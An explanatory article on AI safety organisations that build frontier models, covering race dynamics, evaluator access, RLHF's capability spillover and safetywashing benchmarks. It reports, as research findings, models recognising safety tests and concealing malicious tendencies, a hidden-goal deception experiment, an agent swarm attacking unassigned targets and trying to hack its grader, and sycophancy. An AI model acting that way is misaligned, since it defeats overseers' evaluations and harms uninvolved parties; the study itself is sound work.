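# Safety organisations that build dangerous AI capabilities, and how this affects the race between developers

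## Which organisations are meant, and what makes their work dual-use?

A safety organisation is a company, non-profit or state institute whose founding or stated purpose is to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, whatever work it does in practice. Several of the best-known safety organisations also build, test or supply some of the most capable AI systems, and some of their projects deliberately bring out a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or deceiving users. They do this to study the danger, measure it, equip defenders against it, or gain influence over other developers. The same work can also make AI more dangerous, both directly and through the way competitors respond.

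Most of the work concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. These are mainly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, reason and produce computer code. An agent is such a model that a developer has connected to tools and allowed to carry out tasks on a computer by itself.

### Companies, evaluators and state institutes

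DeepMind, the oldest of the companies, started in 2010 with what Google DeepMind now describes as an interdisciplinary approach to "building general AI systems". Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The merged company says its purpose is to build the next generation of AI "safely and responsibly". It doesn't mention safety in its account of the 2010 start, so it counts as a safety organisation because of its current statement of purpose.

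OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges from backers who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in whatever way was most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to earn a return. Its founders thought that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and they hoped OpenAI would become that institution. The copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) published in *OpenAI Announced* says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the sentence on OpenAI's own site now ends at "as possible", which removes the safety limit on how widely to share the technology. OpenAI later added a commercial arm, and by the summer of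 2023 it had raised over $11 billion, most of it from Microsoft, according to Vox.

All seven co-founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions, before they started their own firm in 2021. They told Vox that they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that a major reason the company exists is its belief that safety research requires work on frontier models. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, co-founded another such company, Safe Superintelligence, and announced that its only product would be a safe system far more capable than humans.

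A second group of safety organisations tests frontier models built by others and trains none of its own. Much of their work consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as attack networks or help someone make a biological weapon. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and became independent in 2023. It studies the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund it, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Some of its work is now close to the developers' own research. In October 2026, for example, it assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research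 at Anthropic.

Apollo Research started in 2023 with a narrower subject, deception by AI. Its main concern is what its *About Apollo* calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It has tested models for OpenAI before release and, by its own account, ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. In January 2026 it changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission in its charter, and took money from investors to build a product team alongside its research. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because demand for its tests was growing and it thought a non-profit could not meet that demand at scale. An evaluator can therefore have commercial interests even if it never trains a frontier model.

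Governments entered the field in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) presented the new institute as the first state-backed body for the safety of advanced AI, with the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. The government gave it no regulatory powers and no responsibility for release decisions. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. TechRadar interpreted this as a narrowing of its concerns in *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, but Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, insisted that the work would stay the same. The institute has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after release.

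Its access to those models depends on voluntary agreements with the developers, who answer to their own governments. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in autumn 2026 a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing Google's newest model. This came a month after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The US Commerce Department set up its own AI Safety Institute in the same season as the British one and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI tests commercial models and is the industry's point of contact with the federal government.

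### Two meanings of dual use

Dual-use work is work done for protection whose product can also cause harm or raise general capability. That definition covers two quite different things.

In the more familiar sense of "dual-use", one product serves both attack and defence. The British government used the term this way in 2023, when it listed "dual-use capabilities" among the things its institute would test: help with cybercrime, biology and chemistry, disinformation, and getting hold of weapons. A tool that finds flaws in software is perhaps the plainest example, and a very large example appeared in autumn 2026.

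PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the world's websites. Its maintainers had known of weaknesses in it since at least 2024, but nobody saw a practical way to attack through them, and work on a fix stalled. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026) reports that AI agents then helped to identify how an attacker could use the flaws and to test the repairs. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED and the Guardian, researchers at a security firm, Calif, built working exploits (methods or code that turn a flaw into an actual break-in) in early August, using both their own expertise and frontier AI tools from an OpenAI programme for defenders. These exploits could give an outsider control of a web server without a password. PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October,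 and within hours attackers had made millions of attempts on sites that might not have installed it.

*Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (Straits Times, 2026) credits AI with finding the flaws. The Los Angeles Times reports more precisely that people found them first and AI helped to show that they could be exploited. Accounts of the damage also differ. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, had seen no successful break-in by 24 October, whereas Amazon's security researchers described broad exploitation. Whichever accounts are right, a working exploit is dual-use, because it is the best proof a maintainer can have that an old flaw is urgent and is also what an attacker wants.

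The other sense of dual use concerns knowledge that makes models more capable, whoever builds them and whatever they are for. One example is scaling laws, which relate a model's performance chiefly to its size and the amounts of computation and data used to train it. In 2019 several of Anthropic's later founders, then at OpenAI, made these laws precise. Developers could then predict roughly how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it. Partly because of that result, the same team led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. Anthropic attributes most of GPT-3's advantage over its predecessor to the use of about 250 times as much computation.

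According to Anthropic, the team also had a safety motive. It wanted to move the field towards systems that read and write, because researchers could more easily use them to study how an AI might engage with human values. One can doubt whether this makes scaling laws safety research, because the motives were mixed and the founders wrote the account themselves some years later. The case still clearly illustrates capability spillover, which is a gain in general capability, at one's own organisation or at others, that comes as a side effect of work on safety.

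The distinction matters because the precautions differ. A developer can give a flaw-finding model to the people who maintain important software and refuse it to everyone else, at least for a time. A better way to train models works equally well for anyone who learns it, so the main precaution is to keep it secret. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. OpenAI had begun by encouraging its researchers to publish papers and code and promising to share any patents with the world.

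Evaluators face both kinds of risk on a smaller scale. Apollo Research acknowledged in its founding announcement that tests for deception might accidentally produce a dangerous model or a public blueprint for one. It also said that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might eventually help developers make models more capable, but it judged this research strongly positive for safety on balance.

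### What a race is, and how one organisation can change it

Developers race when each sets its pace according to how fast the others are moving. Customers, investors and talented researchers tend to go to whoever has the best model, and governments worry about falling behind other countries. A developer that would like to test a model for longer therefore has to consider what it would lose by delaying.

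How long a company can test a model and still release first depends on its lead over the next developer. With a lead of six months, it can spend four months on extra tests and still release first. With a lead of one month, the same tests would let a rival release first, so its managers may cut them to three weeks. If rivals respond by cutting their own tests, nobody gains much ground and every model is less well tested. This is a race to the bottom, in which developers cut safety to be faster. Anthropic warned in its 2023 statement that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems.

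A safety organisation can alter such a race in three distinct ways. First, it can change the speed, or how soon a given level of ability arrives anywhere. Training a better model increases speed, as does proving that something is possible, drawing investors into the field or letting a useful method out. Holding back can reduce speed if others do the same. Second, the organisation can change the care that rival developers take, meaning how much testing and protection they put around a model of given ability. Third, it can change the spread, or how many people and organisations end up with a dangerous ability. A public release, a theft or a published recipe can all increase spread.

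An organisation's work can affect the speed of the race, how careful developers are, and how far dangerous capabilities spread, and a change in one need not change the others. An evaluator who publishes a detailed method for making a model deceptive, together with a test that detects the deception, may make developers more careful and show outsiders how to build such a model, yet barely affect the speed of the race. A company that keeps its strongest model private limits spread, but rivals who hear of the model may hurry to match it. A claim that an organisation has made AI "safer" or "more dangerous" is hard to assess until it is clear which of these effects the speaker means.

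Every estimate of how a safety organisation affects the speed of AI development, the care developers take or the spread of capabilities relies on a counterfactual, even if it is unstated. The counterfactual is what would have happened had the organisation not acted. Suppose the organisation releases a model with a worrying new ability in March, and a competitor was going to release a similar one in May. The organisation has brought the ability forward by two months, which is a real effect but far smaller than if no one else would have built it. Similarly, if a rival adopts a safeguard that the organisation pioneered, the organisation deserves credit only for what the rival would not have done anyway. Pressure from customers or the law, for example, might have led the rival to take some of the same steps.

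People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much Anthropic has sped up AI development, because they can compare what happened with different counterfactuals, none of which can be observed. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and trained much the same models there, so measured against that world Anthropic may have caused little acceleration. The acceleration may look much larger compared with a world in which Anthropic built only models well behind the frontier, where it might have had less influence on rivals and given them less reason to hurry.

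In 2023, Vox sat in on a meeting about a project at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was planning a version of the company's model Claude with a public goal and a hidden one (to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible), to see whether standard safety training would remove the deception. Vox asked whether such work makes AI safer than it would otherwise be, or only more powerful. The hard part of answering is judging what would have happened without the work.

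In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the company's theory that it could lower the total risk from AI below what it would be "if we didn't exist" (Amodei, 2026). It would do this through what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful developer makes its rivals more careful by example and by competing with them for staff and customers. He grants that there is "a real tension" in this. A company that leads the field can do more to make others careful, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that a company that is not in the lead can still influence others in this way, but less powerfully.

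## Does safety research require building frontier models?

Anthropic's case for training frontier models rests only partly on influence over rivals. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic argued mainly that nobody can learn to make very capable AI safe without studying it, and that a safety organisation cannot study it properly without building it. The argument has several steps, and one can accept the early ones while rejecting the later ones.

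### From studying models to selling them

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need constant contact with real systems, because people who reason from theory alone tend to worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Its example is neural networks, the kind of program behind today's models. Theorists long assumed that training might get stuck at poor solutions, known as local minima, while adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misread them, surprised the field.

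Anthropic argues that experiments on small, cheap models are not enough for safety research. It says large models differ in kind from small ones, partly because some changes come suddenly and unpredictably as a developer scales up. It also says many of the dangers that worry it most might arise only in systems close to human level.

Some safety methods also work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to a written list of principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge between them. Researchers cannot test either method properly on a model that is too weak to criticise or argue well. They also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, because they want it to work on models larger than any that exist. Anthropic expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous,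 only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

So far the argument shows only that safety researchers must be able to work with frontier models. The claim that they must build them rests on a footnote, in which Anthropic says that ordinary access to someone else's model is not enough. Customers usually use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers but doesn't let them look inside the model. Anthropic wanted to do interpretability research, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and concluded that it had to develop the systems itself to do this work.

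The last step in the argument is about money, and the 2023 statement leaves most of it unstated. Anthropic expected the computation used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. Few donors could pay for that, so a developer needs investors or customers, and investors usually want it to have customers too. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's revenue reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against $6.7 billion for OpenAI, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. OpenAI's operating loss of $12.3 billion in the same three months gives some idea of what frontier development costs.

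Anthropic had another reason to want products. It thought research alone was not enough, and that someone had to build an organisation that could quickly put new safety methods into real systems. This is plausible, since a safety method protects people only if developers use it. But while this is a reason for some careful company to sell AI, it doesn't show that the research itself depends on sales.

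### Reasons that do not depend on research

Even if outsiders could do all the same research, a safety organisation might have other reasons to build frontier models. Leaders of such organisations often give two.

One argument for building frontier models is replaceability, the claim that if a careful organisation stayed out, someone else would build much the same models anyway, probably with less care. Amodei gives a geopolitical version in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also considers building it too fast reckless, and says Anthropic therefore looked for a middle way.

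Another argument for building frontier models is that commercially important developers have more influence on policy. Ministers and legislators are more likely to listen to a company that makes one of the leading models, because it knows what the models can do and the economy increasingly depends on it. When such a company asks for regulation of its own industry, the request is harder to dismiss as an outsider's complaint.

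They can still dismiss it in other ways. Amodei acknowledges that his company's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit oneself. In September 2026, after leading figures in AI had warned of a threat to humanity, President Trump dismissed their concerns and rejected a coordinated approach to regulation, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic's commercial size also gives governments leverage over it. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A firm that has billions in revenue and is preparing to list on the stock market has more to lose from a dispute with its government than a research institute does, and this may limit how far it can use its influence.

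### What recent findings needed

If the research argument is right, important safety findings should keep coming from people who own frontier models, and others should be unable to produce them. Some work from 2026 helps test this.

In July, Anthropic researchers published a study of the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through many layers of computation. At each layer, its state at a given place in the text is a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers asked how a small change in an activation would alter what the model says, at that place or later on. The effect depends on the context, so they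 averaged it over a thousand prompts. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the last-layer activation at the same or a later position, and E is the average over positions and prompts. The researchers multiplied an activation by this matrix and then applied the model's own final step for choosing words, which gave a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say.

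These lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done" while it was counting. In safety tests, they sometimes included words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed those representations, the model could show malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed. A developer who trusts a test that the model has recognised may therefore release a model that behaves worse in real use.

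The researchers also changed the model's representations to see what effect this had. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, describes a test in which Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, but it kept writing in Spanish. In their response, written with colleagues, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the division in people between conscious reasoning and automatic skill.

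The researchers needed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. A customer who sees only a model's answers could not do any of this work. Some parts required more than the weights. The researchers compared Claude with an earlier version of itself, from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also retrained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and found that it then behaved better even when nobody interrupted.

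The method, however, works without Claude. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Nanda also works for a frontier developer, but this replication needed only a published model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanation of the method on its model-sharing website, includes a small reproduction on another freely available model. This is more a demonstration than a new finding, but it shows that the basic calculation requires few resources.

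Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't at the frontier when the study appeared. Anthropic had released it in September 2025 and had stronger models by then. Gurnee and colleagues needed a capable model that they could retrain and whose internals they could examine. Some earlier work in this field used far weaker models. Anthropic says that by 2023 its staff had found interpretable circuits in small language models, including a mechanism that seems to explain much of how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

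Another important finding of 2026 depended on a developer's records. In July, during a test of hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. As Amodei describes it, the agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. METR investigated the agents' actions and reasoning, and published its account in August. It could do this without owning the agents, though it needed evidence that a customer of OpenAI would never see. Its account is probably more credible because METR had not built the agents.

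Of this work, only the findings about Claude's internals required Claude's weights, and Anthropic could have given outsiders supervised access to those. Someone had to build Claude and OpenAI's agents before anyone could study them, but the builders and the researchers could have been different people. The sample is small and omits unpublished findings from developers' newest models, but it is much stronger evidence that safety researchers need deep access to models than that they need to own them.

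### Contracts, state institutes and published weights

Researchers who own no frontier model can get access in several ways, and each has gaps.

An evaluator that signs an agreement with a developer, as METR and Apollo Research have done, may see a model months before the public does. If the agreement is generous, it may also see the training process. Anthropic has now promised embedded evaluators access much like that of its own employees. But the developer still decides which evaluators get access and can withdraw it. An evaluator also can't easily use a large share of the company's computers to retrain a model and investigate a surprising result, as the developer can.

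State institutes have more standing, but in Britain they have no more power to insist on access. In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had no access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model. The company appears to have been following the White House's request for an American review first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

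In October the White House restored UK access to new AI models after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Although the institute is the best-funded state body of its kind in the world, it lost access to a leading model for some weeks after a foreign government intervened, and could regain it only through persuasion.

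Anyone with enough computing power can inspect open-weight models, retrain them and publish the results without asking permission, and no developer can withdraw a copy once people have downloaded it. The weakness of these models is that they trail the best closed models, by about four months according to a May 2026 estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

Whether four months is long depends on the purpose. In 2023 Anthropic feared that safety researchers would only ever work on systems "far behind the frontier", but four months is hardly far behind. A lag of this length may matter little for understanding how models work, which is slow research, but a lot for warning people about a new danger. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. If he is right, researchers who had to wait four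 months for a comparable open-weight model would lose between a third and two-thirds of the time available.

Researchers also can't settle questions about a particular closed model by studying published weights. Two models with similar scores may have been trained quite differently, and one may have a tendency to deceive that the other lacks. By the time outsiders find a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, everyone who has downloaded the model already has access to it.

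A safety organisation with its own frontier model avoids most of these gaps in access. The gaps could also be much smaller if developers gave outside researchers more access, or if governments required them to by law. The need to own a model therefore results partly from choices by the companies that already have one.

### Safe Superintelligence and the attempt to do without products

Ilya Sutskever accepted that safety research requires building frontier models, but tried to avoid having to sell them. When he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, he said that it would "not do anything else" until it had built a safe superintelligence, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* The founders also promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). If this worked, an organisation could study very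 capable systems without having to release products every few months to keep up with rivals.

SSI raised $1 billion in its first funding round in September 2024 (SSI, 2025). By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). That month the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest in SSI and supply it with its newest processors, which will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. A year earlier, after Gross had left for Meta and amid rumours that larger companies wanted to buy SSI, Sutskever had told his staff and investors "We have the compute". Now he said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so.

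At that point SSI had released no notable model or research paper. In August, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said a first language model was only days away, but no launch appears to have followed. Sutskever's position had also softened. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, he said in late 2025 that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release, because having powerful AI out in the world is very valuable.

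SSI has shown that a famous founder can raise the money for more than two years of work without selling anything. It has not shown that this can last, or that the amount is enough. Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was more than SSI had raised since its founding. SSI may also still face pressure to show results, from investors instead of customers.

SSI's secrecy also has a downside for safety. The company is not known to have spread any dangerous capability, but it has published no safety method that others could adopt. Nvidia says it saw the research before investing, but other developers can't learn from it, and the public can't tell whether SSI is any closer to making superintelligence safe.

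### Whether anyone should build them

Some critics reject the whole discussion of access because they think nobody should build frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in the December newsletter *AI #197* that people have no good plan for the world even if a superintelligence did what its makers intended, and no reason to think they could make it do so. He concluded that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. On this view, a frontier safety organisation may do excellent research, but the world would be safer if it did not build the systems it studies.

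A defender can answer that a single organisation doesn't decide whether superintelligence gets built, because the other developers would remain if it withdrew. This is a fair reply to critics who say the organisation should stop, but not to those who say it should work to make everyone stop. An organisation that depends on income from selling frontier models is badly placed to do that.

Another objection starts from Anthropic's own premise that large models change suddenly and unpredictably. If that is true, nobody knows before training the next model whether it will be safe, and the developer that goes first takes the risk on behalf of everyone else. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a modest example of a surprise at scale, since it came from a test and harmed a company that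 had nothing to do with it.

In 2023 Anthropic planned to start with small models, deliberately training harmful traits into models too weak to do damage and measuring how the traits changed with size, to predict when they would become dangerous. It also said it would soon commit not to develop models beyond a certain level of ability unless safety standards were met. This is sensible, but it creates a dilemma for the argument that safety research requires frontier models. Researchers have less need for frontier models if small ones predict their behaviour well, but advancing is more reckless if they don't. The best reply is that small models predict some dangers and miss others, so a developer should advance in short steps and study each model before training the next. That policy is coherent, but competition from rivals will make it hard to keep to.

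Another problem with the replaceability argument is that any developer can use it, whether careful or reckless. Suppose there are only five developers, all within six months of one another. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped, the others would reach the same point within six months. But that would not happen if all five stopped. The history of the safety organisations illustrates the problem. Anthropic's founders and later Sutskever each left OpenAI to build a safer alternative, so there were soon three companies with a mission to make AI go well instead of one.

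Defenders can strengthen the argument by requiring an organisation to be more careful than whoever would take its place, by enough to outweigh any speed it adds to the race. Amodei tries to meet this condition by pointing to authoritarian powers, which he thinks would be much worse. This works less well for a company whose nearest rivals are American firms that have made similar promises. His September essay also includes a plan for companies and governments to coordinate on a slower pace. If they can do that, whether "someone else would" build frontier models is partly negotiable, and a developer that relies on that claim has some duty to try to make it false.

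Amodei's essay also bears on the research premise, though he was explaining why he favours slowing down now when he had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong.

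If this is right, some dangers can only be studied in capable models. But it also weakens the case Anthropic made in 2023, when the frontier consisted of the models he now compares to bacteria. Building them may have given the company tools, staff and a place in the market, but by this account it can't have taught anyone much about aligning dangerous systems. Anthropic was less dismissive of those models at the time, and listed self-preservation and deception among the surprising behaviours that language models had already shown. Even a weak form of deception that fools nobody can be useful to study, so the truth may lie between the two descriptions.

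If researchers have years of work to do on existing models, safety research gives a developer little reason to hurry towards stronger ones. Amodei similarly believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment.

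## When does safety research make models more capable?

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, may also make models more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers, many of them at OpenAI, developed the method from 2017 onwards so that AI could learn from people's judgements. It later helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT.

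### How RLHF made a text predictor follow instructions

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token in internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. When researchers at OpenAI asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story ideas instead of a story. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

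OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

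The reward model replaces the contractors, who couldn't read every answer the language model writes during training. It is a rough substitute, since in tests reward models agreed about 70 per cent of the time with contractors whose rankings hadn't been used to train them.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning for the 175-billion-parameter version took less than 2 per cent of the computation that training GPT-3 took. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size.

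Whether this was a gain in capability depends on how one measures capability. RLHF at first lowered GPT-3's scores on several benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing models), including ones for reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, and they greatly reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of these tests. RLHF seems to have added few new facts or skills to GPT-3, while making those it had much easier to use.

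The gains in safety were uneven. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and when researchers asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic, presumably because it had become better at following instructions.

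RLHF also made it far easier to build a product. Users of GPT-3 had to word a prompt so that the answer they wanted was a likely continuation, whereas InstructGPT would usually answer a plain request. Raters could also mark down offensive replies, which had been a problem for earlier chatbots. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF to hold a conversation and released it free on a website in November 2022. About two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

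### How much RLHF sped up AI

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), Paul Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), much of which he had led at OpenAI. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of what such systems do. He wanted to reach more ambitious methods such as debate, which also learn from expensive human judgements. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought such training was impractical. He argued that until someone made the simple version work, few people would take its failures seriously or be able to study them.

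Christiano also thinks the work did little to speed up AI. Training a model only to imitate good answers works nearly as well, he says, and others would have developed RLHF anyway as models improved. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to make models more capable. In a footnote he added later, he guesses that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thinks it may have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

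A critic in the essay's comments thought the effect was far larger. They argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. They also doubted that others would soon have done the same work, since the only other capabilities-focused company to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

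Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. People would probably have noticed by GPT-4's release anyway. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

The InstructGPT experiment gives some evidence on this last point. Ouyang and colleagues compared their full method with a version of the 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation, and contractors preferred the full method's answers 73 per cent of the time. This clear advantage counts against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. But the preference rate doesn't show how much better the answers were, or whether the public would have ignored a somewhat worse chatbot.

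Christiano and his critic disagreed less about the total effect than it first appeared. The critic estimated all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that without the ChatGPT release powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic still thought the release might have made competition between developers more intense, and so done more harm than the extra investment alone would have.

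All these figures are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as he claims, he can also take less credit for its benefits, because safety researchers would have had the method a little later without him.

Christiano's point about timing is more persuasive. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. Amodei now says something similar about today's models. In 2018 few people were doing anything to reduce the risk, so losing a week did little harm. If Christiano is right, a safety method that brought dangerous AI forward by a week today would do more harm than RLHF did by bringing it forward by the same amount.

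### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

Safety research can also overlap with capabilities research because of how researchers measure success. If capable models automatically do well on a safety test, a developer can improve its score just by training a larger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often this happens. The title refers to presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety.

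They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including exam questions in many subjects and school mathematics. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Using principal component analysis, they then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, PC₁. For model i they calculated

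capability score_i = (B · PC₁)_i

This single number captures about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results, because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks tends to do well on the others. Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning a safer model, and calculated the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100 per cent that one is the reverse of the other.

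| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
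| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests that people have disguised | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. For comparison, benchmarks of general ability correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. One of the closely tied safety benchmarks is MT-Bench, which measures something close to what RLHF trains models to do, which is to give answers that people prefer.

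A high correlation is good evidence that a better score alone doesn't show any special effort on safety. The property can still be valuable, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect. But the correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models grow, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't. By their figures, sycophancy is one of these, because the more capable models were more sycophantic.

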